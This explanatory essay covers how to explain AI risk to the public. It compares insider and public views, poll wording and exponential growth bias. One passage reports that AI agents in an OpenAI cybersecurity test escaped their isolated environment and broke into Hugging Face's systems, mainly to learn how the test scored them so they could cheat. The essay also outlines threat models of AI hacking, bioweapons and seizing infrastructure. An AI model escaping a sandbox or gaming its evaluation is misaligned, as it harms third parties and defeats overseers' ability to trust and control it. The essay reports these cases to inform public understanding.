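# Explaining AI risk to non-experts, and why insiders and the public see AI development so differently

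## What insiders say about AI, and what most people see of it

Explaining AI risk to non-experts is a form of risk communication, the practice of informing people about dangers they cannot easily judge for themselves. Doctors do it when they explain the side effects of drugs, and public agencies do it when they warn about floods and radiation. AI is unusual because many of the most serious warnings come from the people who build it, and much of the public finds those warnings hard to reconcile with the chatbots on their phones.

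AI here mostly means large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and computer code and can then write both. With access to other software, a model can work as an agent, pursuing a goal by running programs, checking the results and trying again, sometimes for hours. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, including those that a company has not yet released. Companies at the frontier include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. An insider is someone who builds, tests or studies frontier AI for a living. Insiders include academics as well as company staff, and the two groups do not always agree.

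Insiders use four more terms in their warnings. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better, and those systems then improve their successors. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

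Outsiders tend to find three claims hardest to believe: that AI already does long pieces of expert work, that it is starting to speed up its own development, and that many of its builders think it could kill everyone.

### Expert work, and AI that helps to make AI

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of what AI can do, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical arguments. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, and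 mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

Specialists had not expected it either. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. A panel of superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, the famous prize problems that include Riemann's, would be solved by the end of the year. Both details come from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which also gives the best reason for caution. Skill at mathematics and code may not carry over to much else, so the same models could still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

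OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish, unaided, the tasks that its own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents still failed at most of these tasks, and their success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

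These figures come from OpenAI's measurements of itself, on tasks its staff had chosen to delegate, and the company cautioned that part of the rise may reflect a change in what people delegate. Infobae's Spanish-language article *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports this caution and dates OpenAI's report to 18 November. Even on a sceptical reading, a tool that sometimes completes a day's specialist work by itself can do much more than a chatbot that drafts emails.

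The tasks in that report are AI research tasks, so they also bear on the second claim. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

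METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to its strongest internal model guessed that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures don't conflict, because staff were comparing their own work with having no AI help, while METR was comparing the whole company's rate of progress with an earlier period when staff already had some.

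METR's estimate rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, and Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

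Whether any of this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. OpenAI uses the term for the general process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and by that definition it has begun. The Indian Express reserved it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involvement, which nobody has. People still set research priorities at OpenAI. Its pre-training researchers, who run a model's first and largest stage of training, credited human colleagues with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Infobae reported. A listener who hears "AI is improving itself" will probably picture the stricter meaning, so a speaker who means the looser one should say so.

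### What the builders fear

In September 2026, the week that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In a follow-up, also quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he rated the risk from current models as low. His worry is superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, and he said Anthropic does not yet have an alignment plan for it.

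The reasoning behind the fear starts from something that already happens, which is that an agent given a goal may take harmful steps nobody asked for to reach it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news item. People stopped those agents. The argument then extends the pattern to systems far more capable than their makers, which might hack almost anything, create biological weapons or seize critical infrastructure, dangers listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Is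 there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The step from the incident to the catastrophe is a forecast, and most informed sceptics don't accept it.

Others in AI share Hubinger's concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, warned of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

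Insiders give percentages that are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. They call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people mean literal extinction by it while others include the collapse of civilisation. Hubinger's figure covers extinction within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction or a lasting, severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, but only about a tenth of those it approached replied. No scientific method can establish such odds. They are guesses by informed people, which are some evidence, but much weaker than a checked proof.

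Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team read and sorted thousands of comments from academic researchers by hand. The team's main coder concluded that researchers' concerns are more varied, more immediate and more tied to present-day society than talk of extinction suggests. This need not contradict the AI Impacts result, since a person may put 10% on catastrophe when asked for a number and still mention a more immediate concern when asked what worries them. But while it is fair to say that many company staff who work on frontier AI think it could kill everyone, it is false to say that "AI experts think it will kill everyone."

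Some outsiders doubt that the fear is sincere. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That suspicion is reasonable for a company's polished statements, but it is a poor explanation for a thousand employees petitioning for a way to slow down their own industry.

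### What most people see

In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described two people who see AI very differently. The first is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment with AI and worries that it might threaten their job. The manager uses it mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and does not understand the hype. The second is a data scientist at Anthropic who spends every working day watching AI improve, often mesmerised and occasionally spooked, and spends nights and weekends discussing with other enthusiasts whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind.

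These are journalists' composites, not data, but other observers have described the same split. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. A month later, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cited a report that improvements to OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because earlier models already answered questions like what film to watch well enough. The big gains that year had come in coding agents, which most people never use.

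The data scientist also sees things that the manager cannot. AI companies work with new models weeks before release, and with early training data on later ones months ahead, so their staff are often talking about progress that nobody outside can inspect. The manager, meanwhile, sees some baffling failures. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, against 90% for people. The manager is right about the product in front of them, and goes wrong only in guessing from it what frontier AI can do.

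### Ability, danger and benefit

The manager and the data scientist disagree about what AI can do, how dangerous it may become, and whether it will do people any good. People tend to treat these as one question in public debate, but they need different answers.

Insiders rate AI's abilities higher than the public does, and events in 2026 have mostly supported their view, though the doubt about everyday tasks remains unresolved. Evidence can narrow this gap fairly directly. Anyone can look up the Riemann proof, and a colleague can demonstrate a coding agent in an afternoon.

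Nobody can demonstrate an AI-caused extinction in advance, and people who accept every fact about today's AI still disagree about the danger because they disagree about how far and how fast the trend will run and whether alignment will keep up. It is also unclear whether insiders or the public are more worried. Polls find plenty of pessimism about AI among Americans, but Axios observed that until September the backlash was mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. A speaker who expects a complacent audience may meet people who are already alarmed about something else.

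Disagreement over AI's benefits is largely about who gains. OpenAI argues that automated research could make advanced intelligence cheaper for people worldwide. The manager could accept that argument completely and still expect to be out of work. Benchmarks can't settle who gains, because that depends on employers and governments as much as on the technology.

Answering one of these disagreements can easily inflame another, and Axios described roughly this trap for AI companies. If they promise that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people consider their own experience and are unconvinced. If they say that future AI will be vastly more powerful, people ask why the companies are racing to build it. Warnings of catastrophe sound like hypocrisy or advertising when they come from firms spending hundreds of billions to build AI faster.

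### What a communicator has to decide

A speaker first has to decide which claims to make and how firmly to make them, and only then how to word them. Computers have checked the Riemann proof, but the figures on research tasks are a company's measurements of itself, and the odds of extinction are personal judgement. If a speaker states all three with equal confidence, a careful listener will stop trusting them at the weakest one.

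The next step is to work out whether the audience disagrees with the speaker about AI's ability, its danger or its benefits. A talk about AI's achievements in mathematics does little for someone who already thinks AI is powerful and resents it. The messenger should be chosen after that, because whom people believe depends on what they doubt. A company researcher can describe first-hand what unreleased models do, but is also the person a sceptic is most likely to suspect of selling something. Which risks to discuss, and how frightening to make them sound, depends on both the audience and the messenger.

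The communicator then writes the message and adapts it to the occasion, since a parent at dinner and a legislator voting on a bill need different things from the same facts. The communicator should test the message on a sample of people before using it widely, and has to decide before the test what would count as success, because better-informed people may not be more worried, and worried people may not act.

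## Finding out what an audience already believes

Published polls are the easiest way to learn whether an audience doubts AI's abilities, its dangers or its benefits. They are free, and pollsters have already asked most of the obvious questions. But they often mislead people, because a percentage means little unless you know who answered, what they were asked and which answers they could choose from.

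### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

The most quoted comparison of public and expert views comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. Many readers now see the results second-hand in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

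| Belief | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

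The public was more pessimistic than the experts on all six questions, but Pew found the experts more pessimistic about jobs for truck drivers and lawyers. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and more than half of each wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives.

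The results on jobs show how a summary can go wrong. Stanford HAI's highlights include a gap of 50 percentage points "on jobs alone", but that figure comes from the question about how people do their jobs. On whether there will be fewer jobs, the gap was 25 points, and a large minority of experts agreed with the public. A worker can easily expect AI to make a job more pleasant and later eliminate it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found something similar. More workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Employees who hear that "experts are optimistic about jobs" will probably take it as a promise that they will keep their own jobs.

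Another figure in the same chapter is too uncertain to use in a presentation. The chapter says experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%, but Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives the experts' figure as 18%. If the correct figure is 18%, the public is only slightly more cautious than the experts, not badly out of touch.

Pew defined "expert" broadly. It listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and invited those who lived in the US and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so someone who studies bias in hiring software could count alongside someone who trains models. The group included both academics and company staff. Pew had no reliable benchmark for all AI experts, so it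 left their answers unweighted, and the percentages strictly describe only the 1,013 people who replied.

These experts also disagreed with one another, which a phrase like "experts think" obscures. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

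The public sample is much sounder, because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 1.6 points. But counting people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, the response rate was 3%, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

The bigger problem with the Pew survey is its age. Pew questioned the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October, before most of the progress that now alarms insiders. The public also has much more experience with AI now. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet when Stanford reprinted the Pew results, The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) presented them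 as a widening gulf between AI insiders and everyone else. Pew surveyed its experts only once, so its results can't show that the gap is growing, and most of those experts were not obviously insiders at the frontier.

### Why the gap changes direction

The experts Pew surveyed were a little over half as likely as the public to expect major harm to humans. That seems at odds with the warnings from inside AI companies. Alex Turner, who left a research job at Google DeepMind in June 2026, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted both.

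These views differ partly because different people were answering different questions in different years. But one person could also hold both. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, roughly where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it, and expects AI to go very well otherwise. That researcher could truthfully tell Pew that AI will probably be good for the country and that major harm is not "very likely". Someone who thinks AI will mostly bring spam, layoffs and higher power bills would give gloomier answers without having thought about extinction. So an audience can be more negative about AI than the speaker and still find the speaker's main fear bizarre.

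It is harder to say how many company staff share Turner's alarm. People who resign or give interviews are probably more worried than colleagues who stay quiet. Working near technology doesn't seem to be enough to produce the fear. In an early 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. But that group includes everyone from web designers to chip salespeople, so the result is weak evidence about the few thousand people closest to frontier models.

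The public isn't consistently more or less impressed by AI than experts are. Stanford HAI draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked experts and the public to predict specific milestones. On forecasts about capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and where they disagreed the public usually expected slower progress. But 40% of the adults in Pew's survey thought AI was likely to think independently within 20 years, while about half the experts called that unlikely. Many people seem to underrate what AI will soon do in an office, yet are more open than experts to the idea that it could think for itself. A speaker who asks an audience only whether AI is "overhyped" won't learn that people can hold both views.

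### Why three polls in one month produced different headlines

In September 2026, while warnings from AI company staff were widely reported, several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the fullest account of that poll. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of 2.5 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

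| Subject | Politico, from The Express Tribune | Quinnipiac University Poll | CBS News and YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity: 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival: 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
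| Pace of development | 48% pause, 31% continue | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Most want to slow down, very few to stop completely |
| People or machines | | 52% more concerned about people using AI to do harm, 33% about autonomous agents | Even more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting alone |

Politico's headline figure was 63% and Quinnipiac's, two weeks later, was 73%. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that fear rose, because the pollsters asked different questions. Politico asked people to judge the size of a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about something that could "potentially" happen. A parent who thinks the chance is tiny may still be concerned about it.

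Most of the difference comes from the middle answers. Politico's total includes the 26% who answered "moderate", and Quinnipiac's includes the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". Without those answers, 37% of Politico's respondents called the risk significant or almost certain, and 38% of Quinnipiac's were very concerned. The match is partly luck because the questions are so different. Still, it is safer to say that "nearly four in ten Americans are seriously worried that AI threatens humanity" than to repeat either headline.

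The answers "moderate" and "significant" had no numbers attached, so they are hard to compare with insiders' percentages. Hubinger's figure of just over 10% could fall under either. "Almost certain" is clearer, and the 17% of Americans who chose it gave a far more pessimistic answer than Hubinger's. Some of them surely meant it as a forecast. Others may have chosen the strongest answer available to say that they dislike AI, and a multiple-choice question doesn't show who meant which.

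The meaning then shifted again when the result was reported. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". But anyone who thinks the risk is low but not zero also thinks AI could destroy humanity. Politico's question was about how big the risk is, while its summary was about whether there is any risk at all. The word "fear" in the headline changes the meaning further, because the question wasn't about feelings.

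A slanted introduction to a poll question may affect the answers less than critics expect. In 2023 YouGov worried that it had biased a question on extinction by first mentioning a proposed pause in AI development and "profound risks", and by seeming to assume that AI could end humanity. It rewrote the question, offered "impossible" as an answer, and got almost the same result, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% who thought it impossible. Even so, the difference between the 46% who were concerned in YouGov's poll and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't establish a trend. Measuring a change requires putting the same question to the same kind of sample at two dates.

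Questions about the pace of AI development show most clearly how answer options affect poll results. Politico offered a choice between pausing, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of its benefits. Nearly half chose the pause, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping. Many of the people who chose Politico's pause may have preferred a slowdown, which wasn't an option. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, because Quinnipiac asked about stopping only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

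Campaigners on either side could quote these polls selectively without misstating a number. A speaker who tells an audience that "half of Americans want to pause AI" should be prepared for a listener to counter with the CBS poll.

CBS found majorities worried about both human and machine threats, but when Quinnipiac made people choose, only a third picked autonomous agents. The forced choice is the more useful result for a speaker whose subject is loss of control. It suggests that most listeners will readily accept that AI could be dangerous, but will picture a criminal or a hostile government using it, so the speaker has to explain why an AI might do harm that nobody wanted.

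In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, while views of AI didn't closely follow age or party. Asking people what they think will happen to jobs may therefore reveal more about their general attitude to AI than asking how they vote, though other pollsters have found larger party differences on some questions.

These were all American samples. Politico later asked its questions in six countries, and the Greek news site Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* reports that more than half of adults in each saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. But all six countries were in North America or western Europe, and opinion elsewhere looks different. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, people in China and Indonesia were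 the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of them were nervous. Stanford HAI reports that across all 30 countries, 59% said AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must believe both.

### Worry is not the same as priority

A person may tell a pollster they are very worried about AI and then not think about it again for a month. Pollsters call how high an issue ranks among the problems a person cares about its salience, and they measure it by asking people to choose from a list or to name problems unprompted. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed people in five countries and found that AI ranked low among the problems they cared about.

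People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a political priority. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So most of the 6% who prioritised AI, perhaps two-thirds, did not think extinction likely. They presumably cared about something else, such as jobs, data centres or children.

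Voters could pick only two issues, so someone who chose the cost of living and health care may still care a good deal about AI. It may also be quite reasonable to rank highest the problems that people can feel and that a politician could do something about this year. But someone who really expected humanity to die out would seem to have a strong reason to put that in the top two. A fair guess is that many of the 27% would agree with the belief if asked but seldom use it in making decisions.

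If listeners already accept that AI might be catastrophic, more evidence of the danger may only confirm an opinion they don't act on. They may need to hear why the danger is close, or what somebody could do about it. Jain and colleagues at The Argument thought a crisis could quickly raise the salience of AI, and compared it with abortion. Polls before the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 hadn't shown how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

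The Argument's poll predates the warnings of September 2026, and the headline questions that month asked about AI by itself, so neither shows where AI now ranks among other issues. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, came somewhat closer in October by asking how important various goals should be for the government's policy on AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so of competing with China, although most people in the CBS poll had agreed that the US must develop AI faster than China. People easily agree with a statement presented alone, so a list of goals gives a better idea of what they would trade away. But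 this list covers only goals within AI policy, so it doesn't show whether AI now ranks above inflation or health care.

### Asking people in their own words

People answering a poll can only react to ideas the pollster thought of. Someone who answers "somewhat concerned" might have read a book on alignment or might be remembering a film, and finding out which requires talking to them.

Risk communication has a well-developed method for finding out what an audience already believes, called the mental models approach. A mental model is a person's rough picture of how something works, which they use to draw conclusions about it. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues set out the five-step method in *Risk Communication* (2002), after years of using it on hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

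1. Researchers draw an expert model, a diagram of what causes the risk, how it leads to harm and what could prevent it, with arrows showing which factors influence which. Specialists review the diagram.
2. An interviewer talks to members of the audience one at a time, starting with an invitation as open as "Tell me about radon". The interviewer follows up whatever the person raises, in the person's own words, and only afterwards prompts for parts of the diagram that haven't come up. Twenty or thirty interviews usually bring out most of the common beliefs.
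3. The researchers compare the transcripts with the diagram, noting what people have right, what they leave out and what they have wrong. From these beliefs they write a questionnaire, and give it to a larger sample to learn how common each one is.
4. They draft a message that concentrates on the gaps and errors that matter most for the decisions people face.
5. They try the draft on people from the audience and revise it, as often as they need to.

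The open interviews come before the fixed questions because a questionnaire would teach respondents the expert's categories, which they would then repeat. Interviews about radon found that some people thought it contaminated a house permanently, as long-lived radioactive waste would. Radon decays within days, so a homeowner who stops it getting in has solved the problem. Someone who believes the contamination is permanent has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet that only stressed the danger could make them less likely to do so. Few poll writers would think to ask about this belief, because no expert holds it.

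The first step is harder for AI because specialists, who agree on how radon causes cancer, disagree about whether and how AI could escape human control. An honest expert model for AI would mark the disputed arrows, and interviewers would have to distinguish factual errors, such as thinking that programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance, from forecasts on which informed people differ. If interviewers counted every sceptical forecast as a misconception, they would be testing whether people agree with the speaker instead of finding out what they believe.

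A short conversation can reveal beliefs that a poll answer leaves out. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told a reporter covering the October poll that his biggest concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day, every day. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, and said that he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it. A poll would record all of this as "concerned". Most of the experts Pew surveyed would share his forecast about trucks. The robots come from a film that he says people relate to, and a speaker could waste an hour arguing about them. His belief that he can do nothing may matter more than either, since it would make any warning seem pointless.

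A speaker without a research budget can do a small version of this before a talk by interviewing half a dozen people who resemble the audience. It helps to start with "What comes to mind when you hear about AI?" and then say as little as possible. If someone mentions a danger, asking "How would that happen?" usually reveals whether they are picturing a criminal, a careless company or a machine with its own aims. Asking "What worries you more than that?" gives a rough idea of how the danger ranks among their concerns. The last question should be what they think anyone could do about it. The speaker should wait through any silence, because suggesting an answer would bias theirs.

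## Why AI development seems implausible from outside

Some people use AI most days, follow the news, and still think that talk of automated research or human extinction is absurd. This is often a sensible conclusion from what they have seen, though insiders tend to attribute it to ignorance. These people use older models than insiders do, mostly for tasks on which progress has been slow, and they remember earlier promises that were not kept. Like many people, they are also bad at judging anything that grows by repeated doubling.

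These causes could make a true account of AI sound false. But the account may not be true, and some well-informed critics think insiders are the ones with a distorted view.

### Older models and everyday tasks

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that two groups of people were talking past each other. Many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and based their opinion on that. They shared videos of its blunders, such as fumbling over whether to drive or walk to a car wash, when the car has to be there. A smaller group paid for the strongest coding agents, used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks.

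The videos showed ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it gave April 2024. People were judging the AI of 2026 by a model about two years out of date. Willison thought few of them realised this, because an AI that can hold a spoken conversation seems like it should be the smartest one. The name ChatGPT also covers both old and new models, so a bad experience can shape someone's opinion long after the company has replaced the model that caused it.

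Karpathy was generalising from his own social media feed, so his account can't show how many doubters have used only weak models. His explanation is easy to check, though, because if old models cause the doubt, an afternoon with a current agent should reduce it. A demonstration should do less for people who already know current agents well, and they may include some of the best-known critics, several of whom are computer scientists.

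Better access would not close the gap entirely, because the same model can excel at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones. Karpathy gave two reasons why recent gains are concentrated in technical work. The first is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best when a computer can mark each attempt. Tests can check a program and the proof checker Lean can check a proof, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person reading its answers, but nobody can write a comparable test for whether an email is tactful. The second reason is that business customers pay well for coding, so companies assign more staff to improving it.

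Evaluators at METR have tried to measure progress in AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. They estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), this length, called the time horizon, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, chiefly on software and research-engineering tasks. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, the business scholars Hamel and Zanini (2026) put it at a minute or two in late 2022 and sixteen hours by May 2026. They also cite METR's finding that time horizons in other fields are 40 to 100 times shorter. Dividing sixteen hours by those numbers gives roughly 10 to 24 minutes.

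A programmer and an office manager may have equally good AI subscriptions, yet the programmer can hand over two days of work and the manager perhaps fifteen minutes' worth. Each may then generalise too far from their own experience. We expect a person who can prove theorems to be able to read a clock, so when we judge AI the same way, a silly mistake makes it look stupid overall, and a brilliant proof can make it look like a genius at everything. Outsiders tend to underestimate AI for this reason, while insiders overestimate it.

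### Models the public hasn't seen

Company staff also work with models that outsiders generally cannot try. In 2026 the public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model through a leak, after someone at the company misconfigured the system that held its unpublished documents. *AI 162 visions of Mythos* describes the model as larger than its predecessors and expensive to run, and at the time Anthropic was giving early access only to people working in cybersecurity. Even a customer on the most expensive plan could not have checked what Anthropic's staff were saying about the model.

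An insider who says "you haven't seen what's coming" may be right, but a salesman would say the same thing, and the listener has no way to tell them apart. Secrecy also hides failures, so outsiders hear about an unreleased model's best results more often than about the times it got stuck. METR's outside review of Anthropic partly solved the problem, though redactions meant readers had to take some of it on trust.

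After the delay, anyone can at least test insiders' claims by comparing the released model with what staff said about it beforehand. A speaker who can point to an earlier claim that came true has better evidence than one who can only give assurances about the next model.

### Growth by doubling

People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling, a tendency called exponential growth bias. *Intuition and exponential growth*, by Schonger and Sele (2021), introduces it with a legend about a ruler who offered the inventor of chess a reward. The inventor asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first ten squares need 1,023 grains, about enough for a small side dish, but the last square alone needs more than nine quintillion.

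In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the standard experiment on how people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people an imaginary pollution index that multiplied by about 2.7 every year from 1970, and asked for its value in 1979. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but nine in ten participants answered with less than half of that. The researchers then fitted a formula to the answers. A series that follows $y = e^{bx}$ grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ at each step. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report that the participants behaved as if the factor were $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, with α at or just above 1 and β usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who saw a quantity double every year would continue it as if it grew by about 15% a year. Showing people more of the series didn't help, as the title of the 1978 paper suggests: *Extrapolation of exponential time series is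 not enhanced by having more data points*.

The 1975 experiment is weak evidence, though many writers on AI still cite it. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged it seriously flawed and presented it as a case of experienced researchers themselves underestimating exponential growth. Later researchers have found the bias with other methods. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves.

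In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

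In a further experiment, the same researchers told everyone the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked them to estimate the number fifteen days later. Half the participants first estimated the number on four intermediate dates. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others', and they were also more supportive of social distancing. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspected that theirs worked because people were frightened of the virus and heard about it daily. People may not pay as much attention to a chart of computer chips.

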